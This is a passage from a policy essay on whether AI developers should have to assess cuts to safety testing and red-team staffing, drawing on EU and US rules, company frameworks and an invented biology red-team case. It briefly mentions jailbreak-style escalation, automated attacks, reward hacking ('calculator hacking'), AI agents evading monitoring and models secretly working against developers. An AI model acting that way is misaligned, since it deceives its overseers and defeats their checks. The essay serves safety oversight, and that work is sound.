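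If a company keeps running the same tests after a cut, passing results may therefore mean less each year. The tests need to be made more realistic, and the people who left may have been the ones doing that work. Even without this problem, it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings that testers used, according to Alex Mallen of Redwood Research in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

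### Automated and human testers compared

Automation appears to have a strong advantage in Mulla and colleagues' data. People who used automated methods for at least part of a challenge solved 69.5% of those challenges, compared with 47.6% for people who worked entirely by hand. Automation did best where success required a systematic search. On some challenges that rewarded intuition, people who succeeded by hand were faster.

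But people chose their own methods, and those who could write a program to attack a model may have been more skilled or more determined. The classification adds to the problem, because the researchers initially labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so people who gave up quickly counted as manual testers. The researchers also work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the platform. A fairer comparison would assign methods at random and give both groups the same time and money.

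The challenges also differ from safety testing because the platform confirmed each success automatically, whereas someone testing a new model often has to decide whether an unfamiliar answer is dangerous. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's warning that an AI judge may rate an answer containing harmful information as safe because it also includes a warning. Anthropic also warns that a model may refuse a harmful request at first and then comply after several follow-up questions.

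Human testers and automated attacks tend to miss different faults. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often fail to find strange-looking inputs that automated attacks discover, while some effective strategies invented by people don't arise naturally in automated systems. A company that replaces one with the other may stop finding a whole class of faults, even if the total number it finds stays the same or rises.

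### Evidence that could support the claim

The most direct evidence would come from running the old and new procedures on the same model. Suppose the old procedure finds 20 faults and the new one finds 18, with 15 in common. The new procedure has missed five faults that the old one caught and found three that the old one missed. If the five are trivial and the three are serious, the company has good reason to switch.

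The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both procedures missed. If they find faults independently, the total is about 20 × 18 / 15, or 24. Together they found 23, which leaves about one undiscovered. But if both tend to miss the same kinds of fault, the number undiscovered could be much higher.

OpenAI has published a study that comes close to a parallel run. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last answer and had a new model write a replacement. They counted how often the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions before looking at how the model had behaved with real users.

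This automated method did better than OpenAI's older test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. Across several GPT-5 models, when the rate of a misbehaviour covered by both changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the new method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the older test 54%. But the new method greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would show a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers when the real figure was 35.2.

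The researchers also compared the method with a forecast that each rate would stay the same, which required no testing of the new model. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast in only 11 of 20 categories and no more accurate on average. A company could therefore stop testing, repeat the last model's figures and often be about right. The tests were most useful when rates changed substantially, as the simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A period without problems after a cut may include few such changes, in which case it is weak evidence of how well the remaining tests would catch one.

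The study covers fairly common misbehaviour in ordinary chats and excludes business customers and coding tools. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that such simulations also have limited power to measure very rare behaviour. They can't replace a biologist's judgement of whether a model could help make a weapon.

A company can check whether its testers would detect rarer dangers by planting faults in models, because it then knows what there is to find. If testers find 30 out of 30, the 95% lower bound on their detection rate is about 90%, since a team with a 90% rate would find all 30 only about 4% of the time. If they find 27, the bound falls to about 76%. Both figures apply only to faults like the planted ones. The testers also shouldn't know which models contain planted faults, or they may search harder than usual.

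Companies and researchers already run similar tests. Some researchers build "model organisms", which are models with a known flaw, to try out their methods. Kumari reports that OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade monitoring. A company could give the same flawed models and incidents to its safety staff before and after a cut.

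To show that a new procedure is nearly as good as the old one, the company first has to decide how large a loss it would accept. Suppose both procedures really detect 90% of faults, and the company wants to rule out a fall of more than 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of doing so with a one-sided test at the 5% level, it would need to try each procedure on about 110 seeded faults. Ruling out a fall of more than 20 points would take about 28 for each. Running both procedures on the same faults could reduce these numbers.

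Counting coverage takes less work. Before the cut, the company lists the combinations of risk, model version and tools that it ought to test. If testers cover 38 of 40 combinations before the cut and 22 after it, the company can truthfully report "all tests passed" both times, even though 16 more combinations go untested after the cut. Leading indicators, such as the number of unread alerts, show whether the remaining staff can keep up. Neither measure shows how good the tests are, but both can reveal a problem within weeks.

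### What missing evidence doesn't prove

A company's failure to evaluate a cut doesn't show that the cut did harm. The old tests may have continued long after they stopped finding anything. In the formula above, halving the testing time from 600 hours to 300 lowers the chance of finding the fault only from 99.8% to 95%. Most of the decline comes with much deeper cuts. The company may also have private evidence that supports the cut, or may have moved the work to an earlier stage.

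A single incident after a cut is also weak evidence that the cut did harm. If the risk was 5% per release, the same before and after the cut, ten releases would still include at least one incident about 40% of the time. Critics who point to one accident make the same mistake as a company that points to a year without incidents, unless they can show that the missing tests would probably have caught the fault. They can't show this for the Hugging Face break-in, because longer final tests would have come too late.

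### Who should have to prove what

When the evidence can't settle whether a cut did harm, the decision depends on which side has to prove its case. Suppose a cut saves $2 million a year and a serious incident would do $1 billion of damage. If the cut raises the yearly chance of an incident by 0.1 percentage points, it adds $1 million a year in expected damage and is worth making, but if it raises the chance by 0.4 points, it adds $4 million and is a mistake. No realistic number of releases without a serious incident could distinguish between these two cases.

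There are good reasons to put the burden on the developer. It holds the test records and can run the comparisons, which outsiders usually can't. It also keeps the $2 million, while others may suffer much of the damage. Comparing the old procedure with the new one is also easiest before the cut, when the people who know the old procedure still work there.

A requirement to prove that a cut does no harm would be nearly impossible to meet. Even to show that they detect 99% of one kind of fault, testers would have to plant 299 faults of that kind and find all of them. The requirement would also protect useless tests along with valuable ones, and it would treat current testing and staffing as safe when they may be inadequate. It could also discourage companies from adding tests, because they couldn't easily drop them later.

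These objections are much weaker against a duty to produce evidence. The developer could state how much of its ability to detect faults it is willing to lose, and run a comparison that could reveal a larger loss. If the comparison would be too expensive, the developer could explain why and name the person who accepts the uncertainty. Shortening a test for one release might justify only a count of what the test still covers. Breaking up an experienced team might justify running the old and new arrangements in parallel and planting faults to see whether each finds them. Once a developer has published a sound comparison, critics should have to say which kind of fault it would have missed.

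## What AI laws and company commitments now require

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States plainly requires a developer to assess the effect on safety before it cuts its red team from twelve people to six, or cuts the team's time with each new model from 30 working days to 15. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because it sets standards for testers' time and staffing. The American state laws mostly require a company to publish a safety document, follow it and explain any important change to it, and a company may be able to halve its red team without changing the document.

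### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act obliges the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or people losing control of a model. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* reports that xAI signed only the safety chapter and that Meta had not signed. The Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

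Measure 8.2 of the chapter calls for a company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power "appropriate for the systemic risks" of its models. Under an appendix, evaluation teams need "adequate staffing" and enough time to design, run and analyse their tests, with "at least 20 business days" given as appropriate for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators should get adequate time too. Three months before the code appeared, some testers reportedly had only a few days with OpenAI's o3, far short of 20 business days.

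The developer that cut its testing from 30 days to 15 would therefore need a good reason. It might have one, because the 20 days are an example, not a minimum, and automated tests may do the same work faster. The dismissal of six red-teamers is harder to judge. Testing still lasts 30 days, but the total effort per model falls from 360 tester-days to 180. The code gives no figure for total effort, only the word "adequate", and the company is the first to judge what is adequate.

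The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these companies, could learn of either cut through the *model report*, which a company must provide by the time it puts a model on the market. (The Office may allow a short delay if it gets an interim report.) Measure 7.3 requires a description of "the access and other resources provided" to the internal evaluation teams. It doesn't require a comparison with the previous model, so an official would have to compare the two models' reports, and would see the cut only if both gave numbers. The company must also keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk assessment and mitigation and show them to the Office on request. Halving the red team ought to count as a key decision, though the code doesn't specify this.

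Measure 1.3 could require an assessment when a company cuts safety testing or staffing. A company must reassess its safety framework, the document describing how it manages systemic risks, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". The words "will be" can apply to a cut that managers have planned but not yet made. The assessment must cover any failures to follow the framework and the measures needed to keep following it. If the company expects more failures, it must also plan how to correct them.

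But the company decides whether a cut is serious enough to trigger an assessment. The code's examples of reasonable grounds are changes in how a company develops models, serious incidents and weakening safeguards, not the loss of testers. If managers believe that automation will make up for the six red-teamers, they may conclude in good faith that nothing has been undermined and not write the assessment that would test their belief. The next assessment could be up to a year away. The code also doesn't expressly require the company to send the assessment to the AI Office, which automatically receives only the framework and its updates. Each update must include a changelog of "how and why" the text changed.

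The chapter also covers independence. Under Measure 8.1, a company is treated as compliant if, among other conditions, the executive who monitors its risk management doesn't also run research or product development. OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice-president in July 2026, which could fail that condition unless another executive does the monitoring. OpenAI could also meet the measure in some other way.

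How much of this works in practice depends on whether the AI Office has people to read the reports. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They also warned that the Office lacked the capacity to follow frontier AI developments.

### California's duty to explain a document

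California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), these developers must "write, implement, comply with, and publish" a safety framework. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), points out that the law doesn't define "material modification".

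Whether a cut triggers this duty depends on how precisely the company wrote its framework. Suppose one company promises 300 hours of expert red-teaming for each model, another promises "appropriate" red-teaming, and both then halve their teams and can manage only 150 hours. The first company must either break its framework, which is unlawful, or change it and publish a justification. The second can leave its framework unchanged and say nothing. The law therefore constrains the company with the clearest promise most, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. A company can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy, and Anthropic has one framework for the California law and another for its wider commitments.

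Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries, because new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account. A law that enforces a company's framework can be no stricter about testing than the framework is.

Even the company that made the precise promise only has to justify its change, and it can do so afterward. It might write that automated tests now find faults faster, without comparing the old tests with the new. Readers would at least know that something had changed. In 2025, the public learned that OpenAI's testing periods had changed only after eight people spoke to a newspaper.

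Other parts of SB 53 could indirectly reveal a cut. When a company reports on a new model, it must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, so readers might notice if it stopped using them. Developers must also share catastrophic risk assessments and report critical safety incidents, and the law extends whistleblower protections, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A smaller red team is not itself an incident, but an employee who thinks it has created a serious danger has some protection if she reports it.

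Older laws can apply once harm has occurred. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in under public nuisance and unfair competition law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his claim that OpenAI failed "to adequately secure and monitor the testing" of its models. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. The court hasn't ruled, but the case could force OpenAI to disclose who was watching the tests and how many of them there were, which would be a kind of staffing assessment after the accident.

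### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so its main duties aren't yet binding. The amended Act resembles California's law in centring on a published framework, but it requires faster reporting of safety incidents. It also probably wouldn't cover a cut to safety testing or staffing that leaves the framework unchanged.

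Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, which the other two states do not, but these begin only in 2028. An auditor who compares the tests a company promised with the tests it ran could discover that half the testers had gone. But if the company's framework promises only "appropriate" testing, the auditor would need to decide how much testing is appropriate, or have the authority to ask the company for a baseline. Audits a year or more apart could also miss a team that shrank and recovered in between.

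### Promises the companies wrote themselves

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company plans to handle catastrophic risks as its models improve. In earlier versions, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

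Anthropic explained the change publicly, as California requires of a company that changes its framework. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe because the less careful ones would set the pace. It also said that tests often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Critics can object that a promise to stop is most valuable when stopping would hurt the company, but they have a stated argument to answer.

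The new version relies on published safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and on Risk Reports, which argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A cut to safety staff would probably show up in these documents only if it delayed a goal or weakened a report's argument. Anthropic chose to announce its 2026 staff moves, and it could have reversed them without telling the public.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause that seems much closer to requiring an evaluated decision. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed and assess whether relaxing the requirements would meaningfully add to the danger of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change in requirements and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other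 developer's. The same process could be a template for staffing decisions. But the clause covers the safeguards on models, so OpenAI can cut half of the people who test those safeguards without meeting any of its conditions.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and not enforceable in court. An auditor who examined the internal controls thoroughly would want to know whether enough people were operating them, but press accounts of the accord mention no duty to report cuts to safety testing or staffing.

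### What OpenAI's assessors may see

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, which it calls embedded assessors. It said these supported its commitments under the accord, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, the assessors may see unfinished models, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to researchers. Their assignments differ considerably:

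- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
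- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

The published descriptions of the four projects don't include staffing or budgets. According to thezvi, none of the projects covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The choice of material is reasonable for finding a deceptive model, because training records are more useful for that than payroll records. But the assessors could finish all four projects without learning whether the safety staff had grown or shrunk.

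Transluce has the best chance of noticing the effects of a cut. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027, which would also cover how test results influence release decisions. If the tests covered less the second time, Transluce would have a before-and-after comparison, which most of the earlier cases lack. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most capable ones.

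The other route is to talk with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team has fallen from ten people to five and has dropped several tests. Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful only if the conversation takes place. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who isn't on an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer worried about her job might well stay silent as a result.

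Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but several researchers say the assessors' access falls well short of that. The assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might complain about a shrinking team. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Asking to see quarterly staffing figures would be an easy way to test whether it will.

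### A changed document and a changed workforce

Most of these rules apply when a company changes a published document, releases a model or has an incident. The UK's Licence Condition 36 applies when a nuclear operator plans an organisational change that may affect safety, even if its published documents stay the same. An AI developer can meet a duty to explain a changed document with a few honest paragraphs, but to assess a change in its workforce, it has to find out what the departing people do and whether anyone else can do it.

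| Rule | What triggers it | Does a resource cut alone trigger it? | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: reassessing the framework | Grounds to think the framework, or adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined; otherwise every 12 months | Only if the company judges the cut that serious | The company; the AI Office can ask for key decisions |
| EU code: model report | A release, a material change, or a six-monthly update for the most capable models | No, but the next report must describe the testers' resources | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
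| California's SB 53 | A material modification to the framework | No, unless the cut forces a change in the text | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Probably much the same as in California | Probably not | Mainly the public |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | A scheduled audit | No, though an auditor may discover the cut | The auditor and the company, at least |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | A new Risk Report, roadmap or version of the policy | No | The public |
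| OpenAI's framework of April 2025 | Relaxing safeguards after another developer's release | No | OpenAI's leaders; the public learns of the change |
| White House accord | The signatories' own arrangements | No known trigger | The external auditor and a board committee |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | An agreed project | No | The assessors, then the public after redactions |

A bipartisan package in Congress that began as a draft in June 2026 would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to one sponsor's office, cited by Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The June draft would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months, with full access to "company records, personnel, and systems", as described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion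 Draft* (2026). Auditors with that access could count the red-teamers themselves, but their task would be to check the company against its own safety plan. As in California, that check would be weak if the plan is vague.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately would have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans and tests or to undergo independent evaluation, according to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who opposes the bill. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite that part. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and that the form of federal AI law is still unclear.

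## What a duty to evaluate cuts would change inside an AI developer

No AI developer yet has to assess a cut to its safety staff as a British nuclear operator would, so the following example is invented. A developer has a biology red team of 12 people who spend six weeks on each new model, trying to get it to help with dangerous work on viruses, bacteria and toxins. Managers want to keep seven of them and give them two weeks, which would cut the effort per model from 72 tester-weeks to 14, or by 81%.

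### The usual route

The cut might never reach anyone as a single proposal. For example, the finance department asks every research group to save money, and the head of research offers five posts from the red team, partly because automated tests now cover many of the same questions. Personnel staff check notice periods and severance pay. A month later, a launch manager facing a deadline allows two weeks for the next model's biology testing. The job cuts reduce the effort from 72 tester-weeks (12 testers for six weeks) to 42, and the shorter schedule reduces it to 14 (seven testers for two weeks). Each manager knows about only one of these decisions, and nobody has calculated their combined effect.

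The company would record the money and time it saved, but not which tests had stopped. A tester who objected would probably do so in a meeting, to a manager who had already promised the savings. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, see a parallel with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule had gradually reversed the burden of proof, so engineers worried about the cold weather had to show that the launch was unsafe.

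### From proposal to review

With a duty to evaluate cuts, the head of research would have to start from the baseline. For this team it might look like this, in tester-weeks per model:

| Work on each model | Baseline | Proposal | What the proposal relies on instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert sessions with the model and outside tools | 24 | 4 | Automated question sets |
| Attempts to break the final model's safeguards | 18 | 4 | Automated attacks |
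| Tests of a version fine-tuned for misuse | 12 | 0 | An old result from a weaker model |
| Checks on the automated graders | 8 | 3 | A smaller sample |
| Analysis and report | 10 | 3 | A first draft by an AI model |
| Total | 72 | 14 | |

The plan relies on automation for most of the work but cuts the checks on automation by more than half. The baseline also lists skills, because if the five people leaving include the only two who have grown viruses in a laboratory, the team loses far more than five-twelfths of its ability.

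The company next categorizes the change. This is a significant cut to a safety team, so it belongs in the second most serious category on ONR's scale, and the promised automation can't lower that category. A developer could also use a simpler trigger. Washington State's refinery rule, in force since December 2024, requires a team to assess the change in writing before an employer cuts staffing, or increases employees' responsibilities by 15% or more, for longer than 90 days.

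The assessment has to explain why the company prefers this plan to others. ONR expects operators planning a large change to consider different ways of achieving its aim. If the developer mainly wants an earlier launch, it could keep all 12 people for three weeks and have 36 tester-weeks. If it mainly wants to save salaries, it could keep seven people for the full six weeks and have 42 tester-weeks.

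A parallel run need not delay the launch. On the next model, the seven who would stay follow the new procedure for two weeks, apart from the other five, and hand in their findings. All 12 then finish the usual six weeks together. Suppose the seven find eight problems in their two weeks, and the whole team has found 13 by the end. The short test missed five: two that appeared only in the fine-tuned version and three that appeared only in long sessions with outside tools. Thirteen problems are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably, but the five misses show which work the automated tests don't replace.

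AI-drafted reports need separate attention. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models engineers reviewing a safety analysis drafted by AI. In the model, they spend most of their time checking what the AI found, search less for what it missed, and doubt themselves when they disagree with it. In the paper's illustrative example, an engineer alone finds 85% of the dangers and the AI alone finds 65%. Together they find only 68% if the AI goes first and managers cut the analysis time by 40%, but 90% if the engineer goes first and has the full time.

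These numbers are assumptions, not measurements. Under the formulas, cutting the time by 40% lowers the result from 90% to about 67% when the engineer goes first, but only from 70% to 68% when the AI goes first. A team that already works from AI drafts may therefore lose little more when its time is cut, and managers could conclude that the time had never mattered. The red team should write its own list of dangers before it reads the AI's.

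Someone who gains nothing from the cut then challenges the assessment, a role many developers would have to create. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and gave seven of them 0% for internal audit, the function that checks a company's controls and reports to its board. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25% for having a board committee responsible for AI risk.

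*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that an appointed critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. It cites experiments in which an official devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't genuine or colleagues saw it as a formality. In this case, the reviewer should be able to demand another trial and take a dispute to the board. The testers should also have a say. Contra Costa Health, the health department of a Californian county with several refineries, requires plants to consult employees and their representatives about staffing changes. The five biologists have an obvious interest in keeping their jobs, but they also know best which work would stop if they left.

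A named executive decides whether to make the cut, preferably one whose budget or launch doesn't benefit from it. In Washington State, the refinery manager or a deputy must certify, after "reasonable inquiry", that the assessment is accurate. An executive who has signed such a statement can't easily claim later that nobody told her about the fine-tuned version.

She rejects the plan and approves a smaller cut. Nine people stay and get four weeks per model, or 36 tester-weeks, half the old total. Tests of the fine-tuned version still get 12 tester-weeks. Three people leave instead of five, and only after the automated attacks have passed a trial with seeded faults.

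She also sets limits in advance. If the team has more than 200 unread transcripts a week before a launch, or misses more than two of 20 seeded faults, the six-week window returns for that model. Large technology companies already use a similar limit, called an error budget, to keep their services reliable. It sets how much a service may fail before new feature launches have to wait. According to Kroll and colleagues, leaders can often override the limit, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a review afterwards. The limit is useful because leaders commit to it before a particular launch is at stake.

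The company pays two of the departing biologists to remain available for six months so that it can reverse the job cuts if necessary. It plans a review after two releases. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of one major release roughly every 110 days, which would put the review about seven months later. Before the second release, the team has 260 unread transcripts, so the window goes back to six weeks. The reviewers then have to establish whether this model was unusually difficult or the cut was too deep.

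### What changes in daily practice

The safety reviewers would hear about budget and personnel decisions before they took effect. ONR prefers operators to build the assessment into their personnel procedures rather than add a separate one. At the AI developer, the personnel system might block the closure of any of the 12 posts until someone entered the number of an approved assessment, and the launch calendar might reject a testing period below the baseline. The two managers in the usual route would then find out about each other's plans.

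The developer would also have to review some changes that don't cut spending. ONR gives the example of a head of safety who loses a seat on the board or executive team, which deprives the board of independent advice. If the developer outsourced the work of five biologists to a contractor, it would have to show that its remaining staff could still specify the work and judge the results.

A register would show the combined effect of small cuts. If testers leave a team of 12 one by one and the work stays the same, the first departure gives each remaining person 9% more to do, and the second raises the increase to 20%. With a 15% limit like Washington's, the second departure would require an assessment. Moving from three models a year to four with the same 12 people would also require one, because each person would have a third more work, but a rule that counted only departures would miss this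 increase.

The duty would create a record of dissent. Barkett and colleagues want companies to document safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them through a reporting line separate from the managers under pressure to launch. In the invented case, one biologist writes that nobody has tried the automated attacks on a model that can interpret laboratory images. The head of research has to reply, and the objection goes to the board committee even if he thinks he has dealt with it. If that gap in testing causes trouble a year later, the company can see who raised it and what answer they received. The record won't help if employees think they will lose their jobs for objecting.

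The executive who approved the cut would also have to return to the board and compare the results with her forecast. If she has changed jobs by then, her successor would need to inherit the duty in writing. Refinery managers at Texas City changed so often that a promise tied to one person wouldn't have lasted long.

### When an assessment approves a bad cut

An evaluated cut can still be a mistake. Barkett and colleagues recount how Boeing expanded the powers of MCAS, a flight-control program on its 737 MAX, in several steps, each assessed as acceptable. MCAS then played a central part in two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

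An organisation can also change the assessment until it gives the desired answer. Kroll and colleagues describe an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank which showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The bank's risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and it collapsed. A manager who wants to shrink the red team could similarly decide that the five missed problems were minor. The reviewers should therefore define what counts as a serious problem before the trial begins.

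Barkett and colleagues warn that an organisation can follow every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster, so new rules alone are unlikely to be enough. Their evidence consists of analogies with other industries, and they acknowledge that much of what they see at AI developers could equally be a sign of learning. To tell the two apart, they suggest checking whether changes to companies' published safety policies follow new safety evidence, which suggests learning, or competitors' moves, which suggests drift. A board could apply the same test to its register of cuts. If six of the last eight cuts came within a month of a rival's launch, the board would have reason to distrust the assessments, even if each one seemed sound.

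### Objections and replies

AI developers work much faster than nuclear sites, and 20 working days' notice would take up about a quarter of the 110 days between major releases. For job cuts, the notice would delay the saving but not the launch, because all 12 testers would keep working in the meantime. The delay matters more for cuts to the testing period, because the company may lose customers by waiting if a rival is about to release a similar model. ONR allows temporary changes with a fixed end and an exit plan, and a developer could shorten the tests of one model in the same way. It would have to record what it left out and return to six weeks of testing afterwards, unless an assessment supported the shorter period. It would also have to limit these exceptions to keep them from becoming routine.

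Paperwork is easier to justify for a large cut. Three person-weeks is little time to spend assessing the loss of 58 tester-weeks per model, or about 190 a year at that pace of release. For one vacant post, a page should be enough. The greater danger, as at nuclear sites, is box-ticking. Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation can turn into "expensive but meaningless rituals", and that too much of it can be worse than none. A developer can have its own model write 40 plausible pages in minutes. Reviewers should ask for a short form with facts they can check, such as which tests the company would drop and what problems each test has found.

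Another objection is that the people who want the cut would write the case for it. This is hard to avoid because they know the plan best, but someone else can make the final decision. For internal audit, Gomez and colleagues favour combining a chief auditor inside the company with specialists from outside. Company staff can see secrets at less risk to security, while outsiders are usually more independent. Outside specialists in biology may be hard to find, since much of the expertise is inside the developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors check whether a company actively searches for hidden faults, not only whether it has safety policies. For cuts, an auditor could ask how many proposals the reviewers had changed or stopped. If they had approved every proposal for two years, the review would probably be a formality.

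Testers also need to drop stale tests quickly, and having to assess every such change would slow them down. The duty could avoid this by covering the resources for testing rather than the list of tests. The biology team could then replace half its questions in an afternoon, as long as it kept its 72 tester-weeks. It would need an assessment only if managers wanted to cut some of those weeks, and they could reasonably argue for the cut by showing that the old tests were no longer useful. The baseline should count expert time separately, or a company could replace difficult work with easy work and keep the same total.

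A company may hire fewer safety staff if it expects letting them go to be difficult. That risk depends largely on whether extra staff raise the baseline, which they shouldn't, because the baseline describes what the work needs. A developer that needs 12 biologists and hires 15 for a busy year could then return to 12 with a short note in the register. Companies might still prefer contractors, which is why Washington's rule includes contractors in permanent positions. But the duty could also make hiring easier. Kroll and colleagues observe that leading AI experts can choose their employers and do move when they think a company isn't serious about safety. Nobody seems to have measured which effect would be larger.

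Confidentiality is a serious problem for biology testing, because a full assessment of a cut would describe what the testers can't detect, which could help someone planning to misuse the model. It might also discuss individual employees. Gomez and colleagues describe several ways to limit access, including tiers of information, secure rooms and time limits. Reviewers could read the whole assessment under those conditions. The public would see only the tester-weeks before and after the cut and the name of the approver, and would have to trust the reviewers on the rest.

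At a company with one safety specialist, a single resignation removes the whole team, and a nuclear-style procedure could take more time than the specialist's work. The duty should therefore depend on how dangerous the company's models are. A company with 30 employees may train a model that could help someone make a weapon, while one with 3,000 may only add a chatbot to its website. Small developers of dangerous models could use a shorter form and share an outside reviewer. They would still bear a heavier burden for their size than large competitors, which might benefit from the rule as a result.

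None of this would work without enforcement. Ten months after California's new refinery safety rules took effect, the state was seeking more than $100,000 in fines at four refineries in a dispute over how much they had to involve workers, according to United Steelworkers' *California Regulators Fine Refiners for Not Involving Workers in Process Safety Management*. The union is describing its own dispute with the companies. Fines of that size wouldn't deter a large AI developer, but the power to delay a release might.

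### Three alternatives

Lawmakers could instead set a minimum share of resources for safety, make companies pay for harm, or require them to publish staffing figures. The table compares how well each rule would have caught the reported cases. For the evaluation duty, "yes" means only that the company would have had to write an assessment.

| Case | Evaluation duty | Minimum share | Liability for harm | Published figures |
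|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | Yes, if it covers testing time | No, if the money stays in safety | Only after traceable harm | Only if they include hours |
| Superalignment's shortage of computing power | When OpenAI closed the team, if not before | Yes, if the share follows total computing power | No | Only if they include computing power |
| The change to OpenAI's Preparedness team | Yes | No | Only after traceable harm | No, if headcount stays the same |
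| Meta's cut to its risk reviewers | Yes | Only if total safety spending falls too far | Mainly for privacy harm | Yes |
| X's loss of safety engineers | Yes | Probably not, because the whole company shrank | Only after traceable harm | Yes, if they list engineers separately |
| Anthropic's backlog of training environments | Only if a rising workload triggers it | No | No | Only if they include the backlog |

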